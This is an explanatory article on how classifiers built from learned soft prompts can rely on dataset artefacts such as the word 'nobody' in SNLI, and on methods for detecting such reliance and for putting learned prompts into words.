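# Detecting a text classifier's reliance on spurious correlations by interpreting its learned prompt

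## Classifiers built from a learned prompt

A text classifier assigns each piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as positive, neutral or negative. One way to build a classifier is to take a large language model and, without changing the model, train a short sequence of vectors to place in front of every text that needs a label. This sequence, called a *learned prompt*, soft prompt or continuous prompt, steers the model towards the right label.

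A classifier of this kind can do well on its test data and still have learned the wrong thing. Datasets often contain *artefacts*, features that predict the label because of how people made the data rather than because they are relevant to the task. The statistical association between an artefact and a label is a *spurious correlation*, and a classifier that depends on one will fail on texts where the association does not hold. The fault is hard to see in a learned prompt because the prompt is only a list of numbers. To find such faults, Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, had the language model describe its own learned prompt in words, then searched the descriptions for signs of the dataset's artefacts.

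### The task and the dataset

They ran that search on prompts for natural language inference (NLI). An NLI classifier takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels whether the premise entails the hypothesis (if the premise is true, so is the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither (*neutral*).

The data came from the Stanford NLI dataset, SNLI, which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built from photo captions. They showed a caption, without the photo, to a paid worker on a crowdsourcing site. The worker then wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The old caption became the premise and the new ones became the hypotheses. The instructions contained this worked example:

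| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Two dogs are running through a field. | There are animals outdoors. | entailment |
| Two dogs are running through a field. | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | neutral |
| Two dogs are running through a field. | The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction |

The dogs may well be chasing a stick, but the caption doesn't establish that they are. The third label, contradiction, depends on the convention that both sentences describe the same scene. Otherwise, there could be dogs in a field and pets on a couch somewhere else, and both sentences would be true. Bowman and colleagues adopted the convention because earlier datasets hadn't specified whether the two sentences described the same scene, so annotators could defend two different labels for one pair.

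About 2,500 workers produced 570,152 pairs this way. Since each worker wrote one hypothesis of each kind, the three labels are almost equally common, and blind guessing is right about a third of the time. Bowman and colleagues set aside 10,000 pairs for development and 10,000 for testing.

### How a language model picks a label

A language model handles text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first replaces each token with its *embedding*, a vector of numbers whose length is the model's width. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*. At each layer, a LLaMA-type model computes a new vector for every token from that token's current vector and those of the tokens before it, so the vector for "field" comes to include information about the earlier tokens "dogs" and "running". The vector for one token at one layer is a *hidden representation*.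 LLaMA2-7B-Chat, one of the models Ramati and colleagues used in their experiments, has 32 layers, so it produces 640 hidden representations for a text of 20 tokens.

After the last layer, an output layer takes the vector at the final position and scores every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. To write a text, the model repeats this step, adding one token each time. To classify a text, it usually needs only one step. The input is the premise and the hypothesis followed by "Label:", and the classifier's answer is the label word with the highest probability. For example, if "contradiction" gets a probability of 0.60, "neutral" 0.25 and "entailment" 0.05, with all other tokens sharing the remaining 0.10, the answer is contradiction.

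Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, treated classification as generating a short text, the label. A long label word may take several tokens, which the model has to generate in turn. Comparing only the probabilities of the label words always yields an answer, even when all of those probabilities are low. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, note this as a difference from letting the model write freely. In one experiment, they obtained a rating by comparing the digits 1 to 5.

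### Training the prompt

An unmodified model may choose labels badly because nothing in "Label:" tells it which labels exist or what they mean. The usual remedy is a written instruction, but its author has to find a good wording by trial and error and can only use tokens from the vocabulary. Prompt tuning, which Lester and colleagues introduced, removes the restriction to vocabulary tokens, because the model's layers can take any vectors of the right width, whatever their values.

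1. Choose a number of vectors, *n*, and give them starting values. These can be random, or copies of the embeddings of ordinary words or of the label words.
2. Place the vectors in front of the embedded text. Ramati and colleagues used the form "p₁ … pₙ Text: [x], Label:", where [x] stands for the text to classify. For NLI, [x] has to hold both sentences.
3. Run the model and take the probability that it gives to the correct label.
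4. Trace the error back through all the layers to the *n* vectors, and shift each of their numbers slightly in the direction that would have made the correct label more probable. The model's own weights stay as they were.
5. Repeat with the next examples, usually for several passes through the training data.

The measure of error in step 4 is the cross-entropy loss. For training examples with texts $x_i$ and correct labels $y_i$, it is

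$$\mathcal{L}(P) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid P, x_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the fixed weights of the model and $P$ for the prompt, the only thing that training may change. With the probabilities above, an example whose correct label is "contradiction" adds −ln 0.60, or 0.51, to the loss. If the correct label were "entailment", it would add −ln 0.05, or 3.00. So training pushes hardest on the examples where the model gives the correct label least probability. Nothing in the formula refers to the *reason* for a label. Any change to the vectors that makes the correct labels more probable lowers the loss, whether or not it has to do with the meaning of the two sentences.

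The prompt is tiny compared with the model. The length of each vector equals the model's width, and the SNLI prompts of Ramati and colleagues had 14 vectors. At a width of 4,096, that is 14 × 4,096 = 57,344 numbers, while a model with seven billion weights has about 120,000 times as many. Lester and colleagues gave a similar count for T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion weights, where five vectors held 20,480 numbers. On eight language-understanding tasks, prompt tuning did worse than retraining the whole model when the model was small. It matched retraining at the size of T5-XXL, where even a single vector gave strong results.

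After training, the model processes the learned vectors as it would word embeddings, so they also have hidden representations at every layer. In a LLaMA-type model, each position draws only on earlier positions. Because the prompt comes first, its hidden representations are the same whatever text follows. Researchers can therefore study a prompt without choosing a particular input.

### Where learned prompts are in use

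The main advantage of learned prompts is that one copy of a large model can serve many tasks, with a small file of vectors for each, whereas retraining would produce a full-sized copy every time. But Li, Su and Collier (2025) note in *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* that training has difficulty converging, and that the result depends on the starting values and the size of the training steps. *From Weights to Activations* (2026), which rates several ways of adapting language models, lists as strengths that learned prompts take few resources to train and are easy to remove, but rates them lower on usability because someone still has to run the training.

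Several studies from 2026 use learned prompts as classifiers. Janusko and colleagues trained prompts of 32 vectors that make open models rate chatbot replies from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. On all three, a tuned Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with human raters more closely than two commercial GPT models did. *SPADE* (Jiang, Schwab and Li, 2026) detects machine-written text with two learned prompts, one for human writing and one for AI writing. It picks the class whose prompt makes the text itself more probable, and uses no label words.

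Learned prompts have also spread beyond text classification. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) uses them to adapt a vision-language model to find objects in aerial, industrial and medical images. Averaged over 20 kinds of image, a prompt of one to three vectors matched the best result of LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to a model's weights. LoRA needed 174.6 million trained numbers to reach that result, but the learned prompts varied more between training runs. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) uses learned prompts to widen the range of solutions that reasoning models try during reinforcement learning. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, train a prompt on a dataset to find out what a model would learn from the data.

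Janusko and colleagues removed the written rating instructions, leaving only the vectors to specify the task, and Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with the human raters as well as before. The vectors had evidently absorbed the task. But Janusko and colleagues could not separate knowledge of the task from the rating habits of the people who supplied the labels, and they decline to describe the prompts as one or the other. This ambiguity matters little in their project, which aimed to copy the raters, but it is a problem in NLI, where the habits of the people who wrote the data produce artefacts that a classifier should not learn.

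### "Nobody is in a pool"

Suppose the caption is "A boy in a large pool" and the worker needs to write a sentence that is definitely false. The quickest way is to deny the caption by writing "Nobody is in a pool." Román Jaimes (2025) gives this example in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* and counts 1,784 occurrences of "nobody is" in the SNLI training data, all labeled contradiction.

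Two classifiers can both correctly answer contradiction in the example of the boy in the pool. The first compares the sentences and finds that the boy's presence contradicts the hypothesis. The second ignores the premise and answers contradiction whenever the hypothesis contains "nobody". Telling them apart requires a different premise, such as "The hotel pool is closed and empty." Under the convention that both sentences describe one scene, the hypothesis "Nobody is in a pool" now follows from the premise. The first classifier switches to entailment, while the second still answers contradiction.

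SNLI lacks pairs like the hotel pool. The workers who wrote its test pairs had the same instructions as those who wrote its training pairs, and the same temptation to save effort, so the second classifier's rule should work about as well on the test set as it did in training. Either classifier, or any mixture of the two, could therefore get a high test score. "Nobody" is also not the only such cue. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues got 67% of SNLI's test labels right with a simple classifier that was given only the hypotheses.

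Lester and colleagues argued early on that prompt tuning would be less prone to memorising particular words and spurious correlations, because the model's weights stay fixed. As evidence, they trained question-answering systems on Wikipedia passages and tested them on other material. On school textbooks, the learned prompt beat the fully retrained model by 12.5 points on F1 (a score of overlap with the correct answer), but it did slightly worse on two of the five other datasets. These results are decent evidence that prompt tuning holds up when the subject matter changes, but they don't test reliance on any specific cue. The "nobody" rule looks easy for a prompt to pick up, because the fixed model already represents the word and the prompt only has to tie it to a label.

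The learned prompt consists of 57,344 numbers, so reading it doesn't reveal what it tells the classifier to do. In a written prompt, an instruction such as "answer contradiction if you see the word nobody" would stand out at once. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill, 2026) illustrates the numerical format with values such as 0.12 and −1.94. Replacing each vector with the nearest word in the vocabulary doesn't help much. According to *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the result is gibberish, and it no longer improves the model's performance when used in place of the learned prompt.

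## Correlation in the data, information in the model, and use in predictions

A classifier relies on the word "nobody" if adding or removing the word changes its prediction even though the correct label stays the same. Two weaker findings are easy to mistake for reliance. Counting words in SNLI can show that hypotheses with "nobody" are usually contradictions, but the model may not have learned this correlation. Inspecting the model's hidden representations can show that they carry information about whether the word is present, but this information may have no effect on its predictions.

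This matters for learned prompts because any description of a prompt comes from hidden representations. If the description mentions "nobody", that is direct evidence, at best, only of what the model represents. Showing that the model relies on "nobody" in its predictions takes a further argument or test.

A decision rule that uses an artefact, such as "answer contradiction if the hypothesis contains 'nobody'", is a *shortcut*. *Shortcut learning* is the tendency of models to learn such rules. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, trace it to the training objective, which is the average loss over all examples. If a shortcut works for most examples, the few it gets wrong add little to the average, so training does little to replace it with a better rule. They trained BERT, a Google language model from 2018, on MultiNLI, a successor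 to SNLI with premises from several genres. It scored 84.9% on new examples like those in its training data, but 62.4% on examples from a different distribution.

### How crowd workers create artefacts

Gururangan and colleagues compared the words that go with each label in SNLI and inferred the shortcuts workers used to save effort. To write an entailed sentence, workers replaced a specific word with a general one ("animal" for "dog", "instrument" for "guitar") or an exact number with "some" or "at least". For a neutral sentence, they added a plausible detail that the caption doesn't establish, such as "tall", "sad" or the purpose of an activity. For a contradiction, they used a negation ("Nobody is in a pool") or an incompatible activity. "Sleeping" contradicts almost anything a person in a photo might be doing, and "cat" is common among contradictions probably because so many of the photos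 show dogs.

Some of these habits may come from the instructions. The worked example of the two running dogs has "animals" and "outdoors" in its entailed sentence and "to catch a stick" in its neutral one, and all three turned up as patterns in the data.

Sentence length also correlates with the label. Half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, because adding a detail takes words, while about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% for the other labels, which suggests that some workers deleted words from the caption. But even the most predictive words are fairly rare, so a classifier has to combine many clues to predict labels well.

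Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, capture the effect of such habits with simple arithmetic. Take a task with two labels and a word that would, in unbiased writing, go equally often with either. Now suppose that writers discard a draft with probability *r* whenever the word appears with the less favoured label. Of every 100 drafts containing the word, 50 survive with the favoured label and 50(1 − *r*) with the other, so the favoured label's share is

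$$\frac{50}{50 + 50(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

If writers discard one such draft in five, the share rises from 50% to 55.6%. Collecting more data from the same writers leaves it at 55.6% and only makes the skew easier to detect. Hiring more writers helps if their habits differ and cancel out, but not if the habits have a common cause, such as a worked example that everybody reads.

### Guessing the label without the premise

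Gururangan and colleagues got 67% of SNLI's labels right from the hypotheses alone using fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and adjacent word pairs. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI's two test sets, fastText scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label.

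Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on only the hypotheses from each of ten datasets. On six of them, it was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. SNLI had the largest gap, at 69.0% against 34.3%, and MultiNLI showed a gain of about 20 points. Workers wrote the hypotheses for only these two datasets. Of the other eight, four showed no gain and three showed gains of 4 to 7 points. On the last, SPR, which researchers had generated automatically from templates, the network scored 86.6%, beating the best published result from systems that also read the premise. Crowd writing is therefore a common source of artefacts, but not the only one.

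A high score without the premise can be legitimate. As Poliak and colleagues point out, a system might use general knowledge to judge that a hypothesis is likely to be true. That seems a poor explanation for high scores on SNLI, however, where the words that help predict the label include "sleeping" and "outside".

These scores describe the data. They come from classifiers that saw only the hypothesis, so they can't show what a classifier does when it has both sentences. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the SNLI test set into an Easy part, which fastText had labelled correctly, and a Hard part, which it had labelled incorrectly. They then tested three leading systems that read both sentences. The systems scored 92.4% to 93.4% on the Easy part and 69.4% to 72.7% on the Hard part. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the systems relied heavily on artefacts.

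The drop of more than 20 points suggests some reliance, but the systems still scored about 70% on the Hard part, so they were doing much more than fastText, which scores zero there by construction. The Hard examples may also be more difficult for other reasons. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) later found a smaller gap in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, where BERT trained on SNLI scored 90.5% on the full test set and 80.3% on the Hard part.

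### Measuring the association for each feature

A hypothesis-only score covers a whole dataset at once and doesn't identify the features responsible. One way to find them is to rank words by the share of their occurrences that carry a given label. But then a word that occurs only once, in a contradiction, gets a perfect 100%. Gardner and colleagues proposed the *z-statistic* instead, which takes frequency into account:

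$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

Here *n* is the number of examples with the feature, *p̂* is the share of them that carry the label, and *p*₀ is the share expected if there were no association. SNLI has three balanced labels, so *p*₀ is 1/3. The denominator is the standard error, roughly how far a share based on *n* examples differs from *p*₀ by chance.

Suppose a word occurs in 900 hypotheses and 720 of them are contradictions. The share is 0.8 and the standard error is 0.0157, so *z* is (0.8 − 0.333) / 0.0157, or about 29.7. If the word occurred in only 90 hypotheses, 72 of them contradictions, the share would still be 0.8 but *z* would be about 9.4. The association is equally strong in both cases, but the larger sample provides more evidence for it. A weak association can also get a high *z* if the word is common enough. With 16,000 contradictions among 40,000 hypotheses,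 the share is only 0.4, yet *z* is about 28.3.

To decide which deviations are real, Gardner and colleagues allowed a 1% risk of any false alarm across SNLI's 28,000 distinct words, which sets the threshold at a *z* of about 5. A very large number of words exceeded it. The formula treats examples as independent, which makes the test lenient, because the average SNLI worker wrote more than 200 pairs and one person's habit can count many times.

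Wu and colleagues calculated *z* for single words, word pairs, sentence lengths and the overlap between the two sentences. They also included the prediction of a BERT model that they had trained on the hypotheses alone. These are the five highest values for each label in SNLI:

| Entailment | *z* | Neutral | *z* | Contradiction | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hypothesis-only model predicts entailment | 422.1 | hypothesis-only model predicts neutral | 436.1 | hypothesis-only model predicts contradiction | 433.9 |
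| over 80% of hypothesis words are in the premise | 123.3 | "for a" | 63.6 | "sleeping" | 92.9 |
| all hypothesis words are in the premise | 117.3 | "his" | 56.8 | "is sleeping" | 68.7 |
| "outside" | 102.2 | "friends" | 55.6 | "nobody" | 68.4 |
| over 90% of hypothesis words are in the premise | 90.4 | "tall" | 52.7 | "no" | 62.7 |

The values for the hypothesis-only model are several times larger than those for any word, partly because its prediction combines many clues and partly because it makes a prediction for every example. The ranking of the words also depends on frequency. With *p*₀ at 1/3, a feature that occurs in *n* examples can reach at most √(2*n*), which happens when all of them have the same label. "Sleeping" must therefore occur in at least about 4,300 hypotheses to reach 92.9, while "nobody" could reach 68.4 by occurring in about 2,340. Gardner and colleagues describe "nobody"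 as an extreme case that appears almost exclusively in contradictions, so it is at least as good a clue as "sleeping", which ranks higher because it is more common. Ramati and colleagues later used words from this table to score descriptions of learned prompts.

Gardner and colleagues also tested whether words with a high *z* sway a trained model. They trained ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on SNLI and gave it single words, each used once as the premise and once as the hypothesis, with the other sentence empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* with the 50 words with the lowest. The label's average probability was higher for the high-*z* words by 14.7 points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. A similar experiment on RTE, an NLI dataset about a hundredth the size, found a difference of only 2.2 points. The effect on SNLI is substantial,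 and the high-*z* words included bland words such as "for", "to" and "there". But NLI problems normally use full sentences, and Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that the model may treat the same words differently there.

### Is every single-word correlation spurious?

Under the *z*-statistic, any departure from an even split counts as a fault in the data. Gardner and colleagues defend this standard for language understanding in general. They argue that meaning lies in how words combine, so a correlation between a single word and a label is always spurious. For example, reviews that contain "amazing" are mostly positive, but the word can also follow "not" or be used sarcastically, so a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone.

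Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, had defined the distinction differently. They call a correlation genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to help determine the label. "Wonderful" meets this definition, but "Spielberg" correlates with good reviews only because many of the director's films are popular. They looked for pairs of sentences with nearly the same context but a different word. The label changes from positive to negative when "rare" replaces "refreshing" in "it's refreshing to see a movie that", but stays the same when "Kevin" replaces "Spielberg". A classifier trained on 200 to 300 hand-labelled words could then separate genuine from spurious ones with moderate to good success. Human annotators agreed with each other on 96% of words, so people can at least apply the distinction consistently.

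Much of the disagreement is about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that the correlation with "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants to classify reviews accurately, but they object to treating it as evidence that a machine understands language. They also don't count certain combinations of verb and preposition in a grammar task as artefacts, even though these almost completely determine the answer. "Always" is therefore too strong a claim about every language task, though it is a good default when the aim is to test understanding.

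The two definitions conflict for NLI. If the premise describes a boy in a pool, changing the hypothesis from "Nobody is in a pool" to "Somebody is in a pool" changes the label from contradiction to entailment. By the replacement test, "nobody" looks genuine, because it determines the label in that sentence. But it does so only in combination with the premise, so a classifier that responds to the word regardless of the premise is still taking a shortcut. Defining reliance by behaviour avoids sorting words into genuine and spurious. A classifier relies on the shortcut if its prediction follows the word in cases where the correct label does not.

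### A test of word-overlap rules

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a test set of such cases. It targets three rules that would lead a classifier to answer "entailment" because of words or phrases the two sentences share.

| Rule: the premise entails… | Premise | Hypothesis wrongly judged entailed | MultiNLI examples for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
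| any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 and 261 |
| any unbroken stretch of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 and 72 |
| any complete clause or phrase in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 and 58 |

Each rule is a special case of the one above it, so the counts overlap. Training might favour the rules because, in MultiNLI, the examples that support each rule outnumber those that contradict it by at least eight to one.

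For each rule, McCoy and colleagues wrote five sentence templates on which the rule gives the right answer and five on which it fails. They filled each template with 1,000 different sets of words, for a total of 30,000 examples. They chose nouns and verbs that fit together in any arrangement, so that a classifier couldn't reject a hypothesis for being absurd. The line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear in these sentences, so they merged the two labels into "not entailed", and guessing therefore scores 50%.

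McCoy and colleagues trained BERT and three older networks on MultiNLI. All four did well on its ordinary test set and were almost always right on the HANS examples where the rules work. They mostly scored below 10% on the examples where the rules fail. That is far worse than guessing, so the difficulty of the sentences alone can't explain the errors. Crowd workers scored 76% on a sample of HANS and were about equally accurate on entailed and non-entailed examples, so their errors didn't follow the rules. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, the networks generally did very well on HANS, which suggests that the original training data was the main cause of the failures.

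Later models do better without special training data. On the full HANS set, where always answering "entailment" scores 50%, Wu and colleagues measured 54.4% for the base version of BERT and 75.7% for RoBERTa-large, a bigger successor. Korakakis and colleagues got 78.9% from T5-3B, a model with three billion weights. These results are old by 2026 standards, and they come from models in which every weight could be trained, so the scores don't carry over directly to a learned prompt.

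### Information that reaches the model without affecting its answers

A model can't always represent a correlation in its training data. In MultiNLI, a premise usually entails a hypothesis that repeats an unbroken stretch of it. The Decomposable Attention model, one of the four networks in the HANS experiment, can't represent that feature because it treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words. It can only detect that the two sentences share words.

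BERT illustrates the next gap, between having information and using it. In other researchers' tests, the same version of BERT did well on grammatical tasks that require telling a verb's subject from its object. Yet after training on MultiNLI, it scored 0% on HANS examples that swap the two, such as the premise "The doctor saw the lawyer" with the hypothesis "The lawyer saw the doctor." McCoy and colleagues think it likely that the model still represented who did what after this training, and that nothing in MultiNLI had tied that information to the label. They inferred this from the separate tests and did not look inside the retrained model.

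In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) examined the gap more directly in image classifiers. They trained ten versions of one network on photographs of skin lesions and inserted a fake microscope lens into some of the melanoma images, varying the share from 0% to 90% across versions. They therefore knew which versions could have learned the lens as a shortcut.

The ICON method measures how a layer's representations vary across images. It calculates the share of that variation associated with each of several listed concepts, such as the lens, a ruler or the diagnosis. When two concepts could account for the same variation, ICON attributes it to the one that contributes more. It also reports how much of the variation the listed concepts don't explain.

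They then showed images with the lens to the clean network, which had been trained without it. Its early layers represented the lens, as expected for a visible object. The lens's share of the importance that ICON assigned shrank in later layers, to less than 1% in the last two. In the network trained with the lens in 40% of melanoma images, that share stayed large all the way to the output. An auditor who examined only the early layers would have found the lens in both networks and could not have told which one relied on it.

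The usual tool for this kind of audit is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a concept from a layer's representations. Rane and colleagues audited the clean network on nine sets of images in which the correlation between the lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON assigned the lens less than 1% of the total in the last two layers on all nine sets, while the probe assigned it up to 12%. The likely reason is that the network represents melanoma, as it should, and melanoma predicts the lens in those images. A probe can therefore seem to find an artefact in a model when the correlation exists only in the images the auditor chose.

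This is good evidence that a network can represent an artefact without relying on it, but it concerns networks for images. For text, Korakakis and colleagues cite work by Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), which found that methods meant to stop a classifier from using shortcuts could strengthen the shortcut features inside the model. Training a classifier to depend less on an artefact may thus make the artefact easier to find in the classifier's representations.

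### Dataset audits from 2026

Artefacts are still common in the datasets used to train and test classifiers. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, audited a popular collection of real and fake news on which published systems often score above 98%. The real articles all came from one news agency, and the fake ones from other outlets. Each article has a subject field, and no subject occurs in both classes, so a classifier given only this field scored a perfect 1.000 on F1 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms). The name "Reuters" in brackets appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and almost none of the fake ones.

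After Verma removed the subject field, a simple word-based classifier had an F1 of 0.994. Removing the agency's name and thousands of duplicate articles as well lowered it only to 0.981, and deleting the 1,000 most informative words still left it at 0.926. The remaining signal was a news agency's house style, which was spread across the whole vocabulary. Such a shortcut would be hard to expose with a list of suspicious words. On LIAR, a separate collection of fact-checked political statements, classifiers trained on this corpus ranked true and false statements little better than chance. LIAR's statements are far shorter than news articles, which accounts for some of the drop, but a classifier that had learned to recognise falsehood should have done better.

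In tests of truthfulness, the form of an answer can indicate whether it is true. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, studied TruthfulQA, in which a model chooses between a true answer and a common misconception. They ignored the questions and used six features of each answer, including its length and how many negations and hedges it contained. With these features they classified 68.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Negations contributed most, because the correct response to a misconception is often a denial.

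HaluEval QA, a test of whether models can spot invented answers, was much worse. Its false answers averaged 11.2 words and its true ones 2.3, and the six features gave an AUC of 0.973. (The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance.) The same features gave an AUC of only 0.591 on SNLI, even though classifiers that see the words of its hypotheses get two thirds of the labels right. An audit can only find artefacts that its features can express, so a low score doesn't show that a dataset is clean.

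The audit closest to the case of learned prompts concerns classifiers that detect malicious instructions to language models. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran harmful and harmless prompts from 18 datasets through a fixed language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and trained a linear classifier on the hidden representation of each prompt's last token. The AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where training and test examples come from the same datasets, but fell to 0.912 when he held out each dataset in turn for testing. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

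Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so recognising the source of a prompt was often enough to label it. A separate classifier identified the source from the model's representations 96.6% of the time, which shows only that the information was available. To test whether the detector used it, Fomin broke the representations down into more interpretable features and retrained the detector with each dataset left out in turn. If a feature's weight shrank sharply or changed sign when one dataset was missing, its usefulness had depended on that dataset. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features behaved this way, depending on the language model. Together with the drop in accuracy on unseen datasets, this is good evidence that the detectors relied on the source of the prompts.

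Like learned prompts, Fomin's detectors keep the language model fixed and train only a small added part. Lester and colleagues had hoped that fixed weights would make spurious correlations harder to learn, but they didn't in Fomin's experiments, because the fixed model already represented each dataset's style and format and the trained part could use them. Written prompts don't seem to avoid the problem either. Namjoo and colleagues cite Webson and Pavlick (2022) for the finding that prompted models can exploit spurious cues in the prompt's template. A learned prompt changes the model's computation, while a linear classifier only uses the result, so the two may rely on different features. But both are trained to match labels on the same kind of data.

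## How a learned prompt is put into words

The obvious way to read a learned prompt is *nearest-word projection*, which replaces each vector with the closest word in the vocabulary. It can score each word $w$ by the dot product of its embedding $e_w$ with the learned vector $p_i$, then keep the word with the highest score:

$$\text{word}(p_i) = \arg\max_{w} \; e_w \cdot p_i$$

A model of width 2 might have a vocabulary of two words, "bad" with the embedding (1, 0) and "good" with (0, 1). The vector (3, 2) has a dot product of 3 with "bad" and 2 with "good", so the projection maps it to "bad". The projection also maps (30, 2), (3, 2.9) and every other vector whose first number is larger than its second to "bad", even though the model may respond very differently to them.

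Ju, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Is Continuous Prompt a Combination of Discrete Prompts?*, compared learned prompts with the words nearest to them, using prompts of three vectors trained for BERT. On SST-2, where the task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the five words nearest to the first vector were "the", "his", "of", a full stop and "him". Replacing each vector with its single nearest word reduced accuracy from 78.4% to 49.9%, no better than guessing. Accuracy also fell to about 50% on two other collections of reviews.

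Training can change a vector a lot without changing its nearest word. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) describes prompts that make a model imitate a teacher trained by reinforcement learning. In every model tested, 84% to 100% of the trained vectors were still closest to the word they started from. Yet in five of the models the vectors had moved far from that word, to a median cosine similarity of 0.25 to 0.34 (1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 that they are at right angles). Projecting the vectors onto their nearest words therefore mostly recovered the text that training had started from. The prompt's effect on the model's output was more informative. For example, one mathematics prompt made words such as "But" and "Check" more likely at points where the model would otherwise have stated a result and moved on.

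Usable input vectors can also lie far from every word. In *Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026), adapters convert speech into vectors that a language model takes as input. The median cosine similarity of these vectors to the nearest word was 0.11 to 0.14, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for ordinary vocabulary entries. An adapter computes new vectors for each recording, so these figures may not apply to a prompt trained for classification.

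### Prompt waywardness

When the nearest words are gibberish, the reader can tell that the method has failed. But Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Prompt Waywardness* that the nearest words can also form a fluent text unrelated to the task. They hypothesize that, for any task and any text, there is a learned prompt that projects to that text and performs almost as well as the best learned prompt of the same length.

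To find such prompts, they started the vectors at the embeddings of the chosen text and added a term to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}'(P) = \mathcal{L}(P) + \gamma \cdot \operatorname{dist}(P, T), \qquad \operatorname{dist}(P, T) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert p_i - e_{t_i} \rVert^2$$

Here $T$ is the chosen text, $e_{t_i}$ is the embedding of its *i*-th token, and γ sets how strongly training pulls the prompt towards the text. With γ at 0, this is ordinary prompt tuning. A very large γ would keep the prompt vectors so close to the text's embeddings that training could not fit them to the task. Khashabi and colleagues found 0.01 a reasonable compromise for every task and text.

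The researchers used 62 texts unrelated to the tasks: 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. For each text and each of five classification tasks, they trained prompts for GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 774 million weights, from three random seeds. They also trained prompts of the same length without the pull toward a text.

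| Dataset | Task | Labels | Accuracy without the pull | Accuracy with the pull | Relative loss | Word overlap with the text (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | sentiment of film reviews | 2 | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| SST-5 | the same, on a finer scale | 5 | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% |
| AGNews | topic of news articles | 4 | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4% |
| Subj | subjective or objective sentence | 2 | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9% |
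| TREC | type of answer a question asks for | 6 | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1% |

On every task except TREC, the projection matched at least 94% of the text, with an accuracy loss of 2% or less. One prompt classified 89.2% of news articles correctly while its nearest words exactly matched an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another projected to a line of computer code and scored 50.5% on SST-5, about the same as an unconstrained prompt. Where the match was imperfect, a label word sometimes appeared. In one SST-5 prompt, "terrible", one of the five labels, replaced "passive" in the phrase "passive sheep".

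Khashabi and colleagues also wrote five correct descriptions of each task and pulled prompts towards them. The average loss was 1.6%, compared with 1.5% for the irrelevant texts. A prompt whose nearest words describe its task correctly is therefore no better at the task than one whose nearest words are computer code.

Their explanation starts from the fact that each word is the nearest word to a whole region of infinitely many vectors, as in the two-word example. The learned prompt enters the model below the first layer, so every layer can amplify small differences within a region into large differences in output. This fits the finding that waywardness increased with model size. On SST-2, the loss shrank from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest, which has 1.5 billion weights. Waywardness was harder to achieve with very short texts. At four tokens, the overlap stayed below 60%.

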